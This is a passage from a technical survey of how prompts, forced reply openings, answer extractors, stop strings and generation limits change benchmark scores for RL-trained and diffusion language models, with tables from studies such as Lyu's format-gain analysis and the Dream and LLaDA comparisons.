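Qwen2.5 base models do unusually well without a prompt template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that they reason strongly when given only the question, and suggested that this reflects a bias from pretraining. An unfamiliar template could lower such a model's starting score, and the gain credited to reinforcement learning with that template would then include the model learning to handle it.

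In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured how much a base model's score changes when its reply is forced to start with one or two chosen tokens, such as "Alright,". They tested each base model with and without the forced opening. For each model, they chose the opening that made its repeated answers agree most, without using an answer key. They used no chat template and two prompts, asking for the final answer in a box in one and on a last line beginning with "Answer:" in the other. The trained models had learned from math problems only. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over 32 replies per problem.

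| Model and prompt | MATH-500: base | Base, fixed opening | After training | HumanEval: base | Base, fixed opening | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, answer line | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, box | 35.2 | 73.6 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 67.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, box | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, answer line | 55.3 | 71.6 | 58.3 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 85.5 |

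The gain from training depends heavily on the prompt. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B gains 32.8 points with the answer-line prompt and 17.6 with the box prompt, while Qwen3-14B gains 3.0 points with the answer-line prompt and 14.6 with the box prompt. Each model gains more with the prompt that Wang and colleagues treat as standard for its family. For Olmo, that is also the prompt its developers used in training. A paper that tested the base Olmo model with one prompt and the trained model with the other could report a gain of either 39.8 or 10.6 points, depending on which prompt each model received.

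The last sentence of the answer-line prompt tells the model to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:" and has no period at the end. Olmo-3-7B began its reply with "and" about 15% of the time, as if the instruction weren't finished. When Wang and colleagues started the reply with a period and a blank line, the model scored 76.6%, almost as much as with their full opening, which adds the word "Okay". Without a chat template, supplying the first characters of a reply is the same as adding them to the end of the prompt, so a harness whose prompt ended with a period and a blank line would have put the base model slightly above the trained one.

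Changing the first word of the response changes the model's answers, so the improvement isn't format gain. In one problem, 834 students, or two-thirds of a school, take music, and the model has to find the total number of students. When its response started with "Answer", Olmo-3-7B immediately gave 1002, which is wrong. When it started with "Okay", the model reasoned for 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251. Wang and colleagues traced the effect to data used late in Olmo's training, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B, so the method doesn't fix every low baseline.

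Math training also appeared to improve coding, as measured by HumanEval. Olmo-3-7B gained 18.3 points with the answer-line prompt. But the fixed opening raised the model's score by 19.6 points before any math training, so the coding ability was largely there already. Qwen3-14B gained 2.4 points with either prompt, and the fixed opening lowered its score with one prompt and raised it with the other. The harness removed code fences and prose and restored missing function headers, so a base model's layout should have caused fewer failures than in older harnesses. Even so, changing the prompt moved Olmo-3-32B's HumanEval score from 72.9% to 84.0%.

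The trained Olmo-3-7B appears to have lost points on GSM8K because of its answer format. It scored 60.5% with the answer-line prompt and 6.3% with the box prompt, although it solved 52.8% of the much harder MATH-500 problems with the box prompt. With that prompt, Wang and colleagues' grader detects a box or the words "Final answer" but not an "Answer:" line. A model trained to write such a line might keep writing it on easy problems, and the grader would miss its answers. With the fixed opening, the same model scored 71.7%.

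Sampling more replies removes most of these differences, because the base model needs to get both the reasoning and the format right in only one of them. For Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500 with the answer-line prompt, pass@16 is 94.0% before training and 97.6% after, a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 32.8 points for pass@1. Lyu reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models outscore their trained versions when the number of samples is large.

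### Measuring format gain on stored replies

One can isolate format gain by holding the replies fixed and changing only the extractor. Lyu did this in October 2026 with seven pairs of models, each made up of a public base model and a version trained directly from it by reinforcement learning. The pairs came from three releases, SimpleRL-Zoo, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. He generated new replies from every model and scored them with the nine extractors he had copied from six repositories. Then he scored the same replies with his own extractor, which applies one set of rules to both models in a pair.

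Lyu's fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", after "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it counts the reply as wrong. He defines the reported gain as the trained model's score minus the base model's under a copied extractor, and the format gain as

format gain = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor.

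Dividing this by the reported gain gives the format share. The fixed extractor's gain is an estimate of a₁ − a₀ in the earlier equation, so the format share is only as accurate as that extractor.

His main result concerns multiple-choice tests outside the math the rewards had covered. These were MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge of many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Over all 46 comparisons he pooled, the format share was 82% (95% confidence interval, 77% to 87%).

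Among replies with a readable answer, 27% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58% of those from the trained models. The base models mostly ended with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s.", but two of the four extractors that handle multiple choice read only the last box. Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the base models often ignored the request.

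The choice of answer extractor could affect scores more than the training did. The table shows the gains for two model pairs when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. The first column of gains comes from 500 ARC-Challenge questions, and the second from a pilot with 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MATH code | last box | +30.6 | 0.0 |
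| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box, or else the whole reply | +30.6 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | last box, then letters in the text | +1.0 | −16.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | a line with "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 | −19.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | all of the places listed above | +9.8 | −19.0 |

On the Qwen2.5-7B replies, even the fixed extractor probably overstated the gain from training. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 replies and in 7 of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, mostly where the model had written out the option on a separate line. Independent readers found both models 90.0% accurate on 80 of these questions, so the true gain may be close to zero.

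For the Llama pair, the error runs in the opposite direction. After training, the model put answers in places the fixed extractor does not read, and its score fell by 19 points. Among the replies the extractor could read, the trained model was slightly more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.8%. The +5.0 from Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor is partly accidental. That extractor returns the whole reply when it finds no box, and Lyu grades only the first character, so a reply that starts with "Answer" counts as option A.

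Lyu wrote the fixed extractor himself, so he checked it with language models that were given only a question, its options and one reply. Two models read 2,720 replies, and a third settled their disagreements. The format share based on their readings was 77%, with an interval from 70% to 85%. The readings agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the replies in which it found an answer. Where it found none, they gave the trained models somewhat more credit, which is why their share is lower than the extractor's. By the criteria Lyu had set in advance, the check was inconclusive about whether the two shares differ, and no person has read the replies.

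Most of the uncertainty in a reported gain comes from the base model's score. SimpleRL-Zoo reports MMLU scores of 38.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 56.6% for the trained version. On the replies Lyu collected from the same two models, the box-only extractor gives 24.0% and 55.8%, and the fixed extractor gives 53.6% and 57.4%. The trained model's three scores fall within two points, while the base model's span almost 30. The published scores come from different questions, prompts and sampling settings, so this comparison can't show how much of the published 18.6-point gain came from formatting and how much from better answers.

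### Where the format gain disappears

The 82% applies to a particular combination of models, tests and extractors. The original MATH extractor and Open-Reasoner-Zero's, which share the last-box rule, account for 89% of the reported gain behind it. Lyu paired these extractors with the multiple-choice tests; neither repository uses its extractor on them. For Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also reads letters in the text, the figure comparable to the 82% was 56%.

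He also pooled only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, because a share of a zero gain is undefined. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the figure to 75%. All the data came from four of the seven pairs, which were related releases and used three base models in total. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the 2,048-token limit on almost every question, which left too few readable answers for any comparison.

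The effect is close to zero on math. For MATH-500 and GSM8K, between 96% and 97% of the readable replies contained a box, both before and after training. The average gain was 9.7 points with extractors that read the last box and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. Format therefore adds little to the gains in papers that use a box-reading extractor on these two benchmarks, with models and prompts like Lyu's.

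A careless choice of extractor can understate real gains as well as produce false ones. On math, some other extractors reported gains about a quarter too small. Flexible-extract, the last-number rule in lm-evaluation-harness, reported a gain of 9.1 points instead of the fixed extractor's 11.9. The flexible rule from verl reported 7.3 instead of 9.9, and Qwen2.5-Math's extractor reported 7.6 instead of 9.6. A grader that missed a quarter of both models' correct answers would cause the same shortfall.

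The out-of-domain tests were multiple choice and the two math tests were not, so the format gain could come from the unfamiliar subjects or from the multiple-choice questions. Lyu included two multiple-choice math tests to separate these explanations, but the format share there was 72%, 20% or 23% depending on which comparisons he pooled. Ten clear gains are too few to tell which explanation is right.

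The result also did not carry over to the one larger pair with enough data. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a different reinforcement learning recipe, the share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating the replies, Lyu had committed to treating a share below 40% on this pair as a sign that the main result holds only for models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. But the pair also differs in its recipe and developer, so size may not be the reason.

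The format gain was near zero because extraction errors on the two 32B models happened to cancel, so that 2.1% doesn't mean the extractors read the models correctly. When the prompt asked for a box, the base model boxed 99% of its answers, and there was little to miss. But 86% of the reported gain came from the prompt that didn't ask for one, where both models rarely used boxes. On that prompt, the original MATH extractor found an answer in at most 3% of the base model's replies and 19% of the trained model's. It still measured gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points, close to the 10.4 to 12.8 measured by the fixed extractor, which could read most of the replies. An extractor that missed so many answers would still have given useless scores for either model alone.

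The default system message in a chat template can change the format share too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's default message asks for a boxed answer, and Lyu kept it in his main tests. In an earlier pilot on MMLU, he replaced it with his own request for a boxed letter, and the format share for one pair was 31%, compared with 86% and 88% in the main tests. The base model in the pilot gave no readable answer in 45% of its replies, and much of the trained model's gain came from answering at all. The pilot also used different questions and half the generation limit, which may have cut off some of those replies.

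### Strict and lenient scores during training

Two studies that trained their own models did find format gain in math. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) graded every reply two ways. Strict accuracy requires the correct answer inside the wrapper the model sees in training, and lenient accuracy requires only the correct answer. The study also recorded how often the model used the wrapper.

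The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. Before training, it used the wrapper in 9.2% of its replies and had a strict accuracy of 5.0%. A short run of GRPO raised these figures to 53.3% and 17.5%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. From the strict scores alone, accuracy would appear to have more than tripled.

To find the cause inside the model, Du and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features. They found that the model's training had mostly strengthened features for layout, such as LaTeX delimiters and the breaks between steps. Adding those features to the untrained model raised its strict accuracy to 19.2% and its use of the wrapper to 60.0%, again with little change in lenient accuracy. Random changes of the same kind didn't have this effect.

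Another 2,000 training steps did improve the answers, raising lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. All of these percentages fit a test of 120 problems, on which the improvement would be 13 more correct answers, so its exact size is uncertain. A separate test used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training. With 64 samples per problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once. As with the fixed openings, much of the gain at pass@1 came from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

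Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) reached a similar result in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. According to Lyu, they trained their own models with GRPO and found that most of the gain under a strict scorer came from its scores catching up with a lenient scorer's. They checked the scorers against human judgments. Lyu also cites a report from Xiaomi, whose developers observed that their model mainly adapted to the answer extractor during the first steps of reinforcement learning.

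These findings differ from Lyu's near-zero format gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K because the starting models formatted their answers differently. Du and colleagues' model rarely used the required wrapper before training, so a strict grader missed most of its correct answers. Lyu's base models already boxed almost every math answer, perhaps because boxes are common in the math text they learned from, and his extractors read boxed answers. In the equation, m₀ is therefore large for Du and colleagues' model and close to zero for Lyu's. Whether the starting model already writes answers in the form that the extractor reads matters more than the subject of the test.

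By the end of Du and colleagues' longer run, the model used the wrapper in 98.3% of its replies, and strict and lenient accuracy were both 40.8%. The choice of grader still made a large difference to the gain, because the model's starting score under the strict grader was only 5.0%.

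## 2025–2026: Diffusion language models and the cleaning of code

A diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of masked positions after the prompt and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing one token after another. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position and keeps the predictions it is most confident about, wherever they are in the text. The generation limit therefore sets the exact length of the output. If the limit is 512 tokens and a correct `incr_list` takes 20, the model still has to fill the other 492 positions. A chat version usually fills them with end-of-text tokens, which the harness drops. A base model may fill them with another task or a repeat of the instructions, which the harness has to cut off.

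The field is small, and its papers keep testing the same few models on HumanEval, MBPP, GSM8K and MATH. The two that appear most often are LLaDA-8B, which was trained as a diffusion model from the start, and Dream-7B, which its developers converted from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. Each has a base version and a chat version called Instruct. Because so many groups have scored the same models, a reader can see how much a score varies when only the people running the test differ.

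### Stop strings without a left-to-right order

A harness for autoregressive models can end generation as soon as a stop string appears, because everything before it is already complete. A diffusion model may write MBPP's end marker, `[DONE]`, while parts of the program above it are still masked. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (Ben-Hamu, Gat et al., 2025) therefore also requires the model to have filled every position before the marker. The paper applies this rule to finished outputs, which works because the model fills the whole length anyway.

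On MBPP, Dream's answers average about 50 tokens, but the base model, filling one position per step, needed about 102 steps to complete both the program and the marker below it. Ben-Hamu and colleagues found that the model spent the extra steps on text after the marker, where it can easily repeat the prompt's instructions. LLaDA needed about 225 steps for answers of about 60 tokens.

The rule for ending an answer also affects reported speed. Ben-Hamu and colleagues tested a method that fills several positions at once. With Dream on MBPP, their fastest setting was 6.0 times as fast as generating one token per step when all 512 positions counted, and 4.0 times when the count ended at `[DONE]`. When the model also had to generate text in blocks of 64 tokens, the speedup fell to 3.1 times. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 59% throughout. They did not claim the sixfold speedup and estimated the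 real gain at two to three times.

### Dream's missing points on MBPP

Shu and colleagues tested Deferred Commitment Decoding, a new decoding order that leaves uncertain tokens masked until more of the nearby text is in place. For Dream and LLaDA, they used lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.8 and code-cleaning scripts from Fast-dLLM, an earlier method for faster decoding. They limited generation to 512 tokens and set no stop strings.

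The table gives their scores, in percent, for the usual block-by-block order. The published scores for Dream's base version come from its developers, and the published score in the last row is for the full MATH test.

| Benchmark | Prompt and extraction | Dream base, published | Dream base, Shu | Dream Instruct, Shu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | zero-shot, fences removed, syntax-tree extraction | 57.9 | 48.2 | 54.3 |
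| MBPP | three-shot, same cleaning | 56.2 | 13.8 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | five-shot, flexible-extract | 77.2 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| MATH-500 | zero-shot, boxed answer | 39.6 | 12.0 | 44.8 |

The base model lost 42 points on MBPP and almost nothing on GSM8K. Its developers used four worked examples on MBPP, and Shu and colleagues used three. That difference can't explain much of the loss, because Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, also used three and got 55.4%. They let the model fill 1,024 positions, so a long output isn't enough to cause the loss either.

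Shu and colleagues suspect that the missing stop strings are the cause, which fits what Ben-Hamu's group saw Dream do after the marker. The number of decoding steps is also consistent with this. In each step, the harness let the model fill every position it was at least 90% sure of, so a tail of end-of-text tokens takes few steps and a tail of new text takes many. On MBPP, Dream's base version needed 120 steps on average and its Instruct version 28. On GSM8K, where the scores nearly agree, they needed 65 and 56. The step count is only suggestive, though, because LLaDA's Instruct version took 108 steps on MBPP and still scored 39.8%, close to its published 41.0%.

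The extra text probably lowers the score during code extraction. If the Fast-dLLM scripts keep the longest stretch of valid Python, as EvalPlus's sanitizer does, a longer program for an invented task would replace the correct one. On HumanEval, the harness has the name of the required function, and the prompt has no worked examples that could lead the model to invent another task. These differences would explain why the base version's HumanEval score fell so much less.

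Missing stop strings alone may not explain the 13.8%. According to Xue and colleagues, Dream's developers also turned off truncation at stop strings, at least on HumanEval, where an external sanitizer cleaned the code. Leaving out stop strings is harmless if a later step removes the extra text. The most likely cause is therefore the lack of stop strings combined with a cleaning step that didn't suit MBPP's few-shot prompt. Anyone with the stored outputs could test this without rerunning the model, by cutting each output at `[DONE]` and grading what is left.

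The MATH-500 result has more possible causes. The model may have boxed a second answer to a problem it invented, and the prompt had no worked examples to show the format. The prompt's sample reply, as printed in the appendix, also has `boxed{...}` without the backslash. That may be only a printing error, but if the model copied it exactly, a search for `\boxed{` would miss the answer. Xue's group used four worked examples and got 34.8%.

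Shu and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because they used the same settings in every experiment. That would hold if the harness missed the same share of correct programs under both decoding orders. If the true MBPP score is 56.2%, the harness missed about 75% of them. The new order raised the reported MBPP score from 13.8% to 17.0%. With equal error rates, that 3.2-point gain would mean a true gain of 13 points, which is hard to believe of a change in decoding order. More likely, the new order changed what the model wrote after its answer. Shu and colleagues made twelve comparisons with Dream's base version, three on each benchmark. In the nine that weren't on MBPP, the new order lowered the score by 0.1 points on average, so all of its average gain on the base version comes from MBPP, where the harness missed most of the correct programs. The gains on the Instruct version, 2.6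 points on average, don't have this problem.

### One model in six setups

When Ben-Hamu's group ran the standard HumanEval script on raw outputs from the base version of Dream, the score was around 8% below the published one. The model sometimes put its code inside a markdown fence, and the script counted those answers as failures. Extracting the function from the fenced block reduced the gap to under 2%. The group cleaned only Dream's HumanEval outputs and ran the standard scripts directly on all others, including LLaDA's. This doesn't affect their own results, which compare decoding methods on one model at a time, but it would matter to anyone using their scores to compare Dream with LLaDA.

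Xue and colleagues found a larger gap while introducing their own diffusion models, converted from Qwen3.5. To check their harness, they scored four rival models and compared the results with the published figures. Across the 18 scores, the median difference was about two points. The six scores on GSM8K and the multiple-choice test MMLU were all within 2.3 points of the published ones. The twelve code scores agreed less well, and ten were below the published ones, two of them by about 13 points.

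Xue's group measured Dream's HumanEval score at 44.5%, while Dream's developers reported 57.9%. The developers sampled at a nonzero temperature, used 512 positions and ran the sanitizer. Xue's group always chose the token with the highest confidence and used 1,024 positions. The group attributes the gap to choices in generation or post-processing, but doesn't separate the two. Ben-Hamu's result suggests that code fences could account for more than half of the gap.

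The other is the MBPP score of Dream-Coder-7B, a related model for programming, which was 62.4% instead of the published 75.9%. Here the two groups used different problems. The published score is for EvalPlus's 378 tasks without worked examples, and the new one is for the usual 500 tasks with three. On the same 378 tasks with EvalPlus's extra tests, Xue's group got 65.1%, which is above the published 61.6%. The extra tests lowered the model's score by 14.3 points in its developers' evaluation. If they lowered it by about as much in Xue's, the model would have scored around 79% without them, which is above the published 75.9%.

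The widest spread in Dream's scores appears within a single paper, *dLLM* (Zhou, Chen and Tong, 2026), which presents a toolkit for training and testing diffusion models. With settings copied from Dream's developers, the base version scored 56.7% on HumanEval. The same model scores 15.85% elsewhere in the paper, as the starting point for a fine-tuning experiment.

The second figure comes from the evaluation code of d1, a project that trains diffusion models to reason. This code has its own prompts and its own way of extracting answers. Zhou and colleagues also made the fine-tuned models begin every reply with a tag that opens a reasoning section, and it is unclear whether they did the same for the untuned models. Being made to write prose before a function could easily be enough to make a base model fail. The MBPP problems also seem to differ. Every d1 score on MBPP in the paper corresponds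 to a whole number of problems out of 257 rather than 500, which suggests that d1 uses the hand-corrected version of the benchmark.

Whatever the cause, Dream's HumanEval score drops much more than LLaDA's in the d1 pipeline. With the developers' settings, Dream's base model scores 56.7% and LLaDA's scores 32.9%. In the d1 pipeline, Dream scores 15.85% and LLaDA 25.0%. Fine-tuning then appears to raise Dream's score by 14 points, to 29.88%, still far below the 56.7% that the untuned model gets with the developers' settings. As with the base models in reinforcement learning studies, a low starting score leaves room for a gain that may owe little to better programming.

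The next table gives the scores of Dream's base version in percent. The Fast-dLLM figures come from its developers, as listed by Zhou's group, and are for a limit of 512 tokens and one token per step.

| Setup | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Dream's developers | 57.9 | 56.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, developers' settings | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Fast-dLLM's developers | 54.3 | 55.6 |
| Xue and colleagues | 44.5 | 55.4 |
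| Shu and colleagues | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues, d1 pipeline | 15.9 | 23.0 |

Xue's setup gives Dream low scores only on HumanEval, and Shu's does so mainly on MBPP. A general weakness in the model would not easily explain this difference, but it would be expected if each harness mishandled a different feature of the model's output.

LLaDA's Instruct version shows the reverse pattern on MBPP. With parallel decoding, no caching and a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 15.0% in the Fast-dLLM paper and 39.8% in the paper by Shu's group. Dream's base version scored 55.4% and 13.8%, respectively. Dream is therefore 40 points ahead of LLaDA in the first paper and 26 points behind in the second, with the same weights and nearly the same decoding method.

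Raising the generation limit changes a diffusion model's prediction for every token, because the model takes the masked positions as part of its input. With a left-to-right model, a higher limit can only give unfinished answers more room. In Fast-dLLM's results, going from 256 to 512 tokens cut LLaDA Instruct's MBPP score from 29.4% to 14.8% and left Dream's near 56%. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with their own code, LLaDA's MBPP score fell only from 36.4% to 32.2% and its HumanEval score rose from 38.4% to 48.2%, so no single limit was best for this model on both benchmarks.

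### The fence audit

All of these comparisons change several settings at once. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) graded the same outputs twice and changed only the handling of code fences, which makes for a cleaner comparison.

They study whether diffusion models can repair code. In principle, such a model can go back over a finished program, mask the tokens it gives a low probability and predict them again. To test this, they took reference solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and EvalPlus's extended versions of both, and changed one token in each solution, either an operator, a name or a number. In a function that tests for prime numbers, for example, `if n % k == 0` becomes `if n % k != 0`. They kept only the programs that then failed their tests, which left 3,184 in twelve groups, one for each combination of dataset and type of error. In each round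 of repair, the model masks every token to which it gives a probability of 0.9 or less, then predicts the masked tokens again.

The study compared three versions of LLaDA-8B to test whether training a model to correct wrong tokens makes it better at spotting errors. The first is the base model. The second, MDLM, was trained further on code with the usual diffusion objective, which gives feedback only at masked positions. The third, CDLM, was trained on the same data, but some of the visible tokens were wrong and the model also learned to correct those.

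The training data contained markdown fences, and both trained versions learned to write them, while the base model never wrote any. Any fence left in a program makes it fail, however good the repair is.

The layout of HumanEval+ made this much worse. Every HumanEval+ program in the test starts with a blank line and ends with two line breaks. The model can edit these positions like any others, and the trained versions filled them with fences. After one round, 78.7% of MDLM's HumanEval+ programs and 94.9% of CDLM's contained a fence. On the other three datasets, the share never exceeded 8.9%.

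Zhang and colleagues then cut every program at its first fence and ran the tests again. The table shows the percentage of programs repaired, averaged over the groups. The rows without HumanEval+ cover the nine remaining groups, and the last row is an average of the group scores that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Rounds and grading | Base | MDLM | CDLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, raw | 55.1 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
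| One round, cut at the first fence | 55.1 | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| One round, raw, without HumanEval+ | 53.3 | 59.2 | 69.9 |
| Four rounds, raw | 59.5 | 46.0 | 51.8 |
| Four rounds, cut at the first fence | 59.5 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Four rounds, cut, without HumanEval+ | 57.5 | 60.5 | 70.6 |

The base model has the highest raw score, and further training of either kind seems to do harm. With the code fences removed, the base model scores lowest and CDLM leads it by 17.4 points. The same grader scored every version both times. If the scores without fences are close to the truth, raw grading missed none of the base model's correct repairs, 21% of MDLM's, and 27% of those by CDLM, the best version at the task.

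Zhang and colleagues' cleaning rule happens to favor their own method, which might raise suspicion, but they justify the rule by the fence counts rather than by the scores it produces. None of the base model's 6,368 outputs across both numbers of rounds contains a fence, so the rule can't have removed anything from them. The third row of the table gives further support. It involves no cutting, and with HumanEval+ left out, the three versions already rank in the same order as after cutting.

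The rule has a fault that works against CDLM. Over four rounds, CDLM often writes an opening fence on the blank first line of a HumanEval+ program. Cutting at the first fence leaves that program empty, so it fails. On the three HumanEval+ groups, CDLM's score after cutting drops from 71–78% after one round to 35–39% after four. The table's headline lead over the base model after four rounds, 2.8 points, is therefore probably far too small; without HumanEval+, the lead is 13.1 points.

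A rule that deleted the fence and kept the code after it would avoid this. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues use such a rule when a smaller model writes HumanEval solutions from scratch. If there is a fenced block, they extract its contents and pass them to a syntax-based sanitizer. When a program begins with a fence, this rule keeps the code that the other rule discards.

There is also a case for the raw scores. The model's input was a program with one wrong token, and nothing in the task called for a chat-style reply. An editor that used CDLM to fix code in place would leave backticks in the file, so for users of these exact models, the raw score better reflects what they would get. But the experiment compared two ways of training, and both trained versions learned to add code fences from the same data. Counting the fences as errors would mostly measure the effects of that data and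 of the blank lines in HumanEval+.

The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary code generation, where a model doesn't start from a program with editable blank lines. Grading also adds some noise. In the audit, the base model's score in one group changed by one program between two gradings of identical text, because the tests for one HumanEval+ problem sometimes time out.

### Official settings or one fixed setting

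Papers on diffusion language models have handled evaluation settings in two ways. Zhou and colleagues try to reproduce the official settings for every model and benchmark, including prompts, decoding and output cleaning. They argue that diffusion models are unusually sensitive to these settings and that earlier papers tuned them separately for each task, so scores under a shared setting would mostly reflect which model it happened to suit. Xue and colleagues instead use one decoding scheme for all models and ignore the released recipes.

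The first policy gives each model its best chance and makes the harness easy to check against published scores. On code, Zhou's group usually came within about two and a half points of those scores. But matching the settings takes manual work for each pair of model and task, and it doesn't always reproduce the published score. Their MATH score for Dream's Instruct version is 48.6%, against a published 39.2%. The results also depend on how much tuning the developers did. If one team tried twenty settings and another tried two, that extra effort contributes to the gap between their models' scores.

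Using one fixed setting removes the advantage of a model-specific sanitizer, but it doesn't give every model the same error rate. Xue's new 9-billion-parameter model scores 64.0% on HumanEval after its shorter training run, 19.5 points ahead of Dream's base version under the shared setting and 6.1 points ahead of Dream's published score. The first lead is probably too large because the harness marked some of Dream's correct programs wrong. The second compares a model tested under a plain setup with one that had its own sanitizer. The true lead could lie between the two, a range readers can see only because Xue's group published both numbers.

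The choice also affects their summary of the results, in which they report that the new model has the highest score of the larger diffusion models on four of seven benchmarks. One of the four is GSM8K, where it beats Dream by one problem out of 1,319. Against the rivals' published scores, it would lose first place on both GSM8K (75.0% to 77.2%) and HumanEval+ (59.2% to 60.4%).

Shu and colleagues mixed the two policies. They tested Dream and LLaDA under their common setting, but tested NBDiff with a different harness, OpenCompass, and the prompts from that model's original paper. Their table lists HumanEval scores of 82.3% for NBDiff and 43.3% for LLaDA. It is sound for comparing decoding orders on NBDiff, but the difference in setup makes it a poor basis for ranking NBDiff against the other models.

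A fixed setting seems the better starting point for ranking models, provided the extractor can handle every compared model's output format. A paper can fix the number of positions and the decoding order for all models and still use a grader that handles code fences, missing end markers and surplus text.

Prompt format can change both scores and rankings. Xue and colleagues reran MBPP, changing only the prompt's usual begin and done markers to a plain Python fence. LLaDA's base version lost 1.4 points, Dream's gained 0.4, and the longer-trained version of the smallest new model gained 6.2. The shorter-trained version of their 2-billion-parameter model beats CoDA, a rival of similar size, by 34.2% to 33.8% with the usual markers, but loses by 37.0% to 34.4% with the fence.

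## 2026: Experiments that change one harness setting at a time

Several experiments from 2026 change a single setting and keep the rest fixed, whereas the six setups for Dream differed in many ways at once. In the cleanest design, researchers generate a model's replies once and run several graders on them, so every difference in score comes from grading. To test a prompt or a decoding setting, they have to keep the same grader and generate new replies.

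Generating new replies adds noise, even when the model always picks the most likely token. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K problems and changed only the attention backend, the low-level code for one part of the model's arithmetic. The text of 55.1% of the replies changed, and accuracy moved from 90.2% to 92.6%, or six problems. Repeated runs with the same backend differed in under 1% of replies. A two-point difference attributed to a new prompt could therefore come from a software change. Grading the same stored replies removes that possibility, though someone still has to read a sample of them to learn which grader is right.

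### Extractors

Verma stored Qwen3-8B's replies to all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and applied three extraction rules to them.

| Rule | Accuracy | Replies scored correct |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 90.37% | 1,192 |
| Number after `####` | 87.87% | 1,159 |
| Number after a phrase or equals sign, or else the last number | 54.59% | 720 |

The marker rule missed some correct replies that continued past the hash signs and gave the final value later, where the last-number rule found it. The phrase rule often picked up an intermediate result. It uses the last number only when its patterns match nothing, so the patterns must have made it miss at least 472 correct answers.

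The 35.8-point spread depends on the phrase rule, which a careful evaluator would discard. That rule went wrong on more than a third of the replies, so reading ten at random would reveal the fault about 99% of the time. The other two rules work much like flexible-extract and strict-match, which researchers use daily. The scores from these two rules differ by 2.5 points, a gap that is harder to notice and as large as many published improvements.

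In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on code. They asked eight open models to translate programs between languages, then applied four extractors to the same translations. The table gives the percentage of translations that passed their tests for four of the models.

| Extractor | Codestral | Dolphin-Mixtral | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
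| Delete the fences | 23.68 | 24.43 | 11.25 | 15.61 |
| Delete the fences and known opening phrases | 53.30 | 26.02 | 17.41 | 21.52 |
| Assume the reply starts with code and ends at a fence | 53.57 | 25.25 | 0.00 | 5.40 |
| Score each line as code or prose | 56.29 | 27.53 | 17.91 | 23.14 |

When the extractor deletes only the code fences, Codestral, a model trained for code, scores slightly below Dolphin-Mixtral because Codestral often adds a comment in plain English. With every other extractor, Codestral scores about twice as high as Dolphin-Mixtral. One extractor assumes a fixed layout because the prompt ended with an opening fence, but Llama 3 began with a remark anyway and scored zero with that extractor.

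Line scoring, Kowalczuk and colleagues' own method, adds points for signs of code, such as a semicolon at the end of a line, and subtracts them for signs of prose, such as a bullet point. It produces the highest score for every model. A higher score is better evidence of correct extraction in code than in math, because a badly extracted program is unlikely to pass tests by accident. Across the eight models, line scoring gives scores 0.5 to 3.0 points higher than deleting fences and opening phrases, so two sensible extractors produce similar scores.

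### Generation limits

For the generation limit, Verma kept the model, prompts and extractor fixed and ran GSM8K at seven limits, with Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode off.

| Limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

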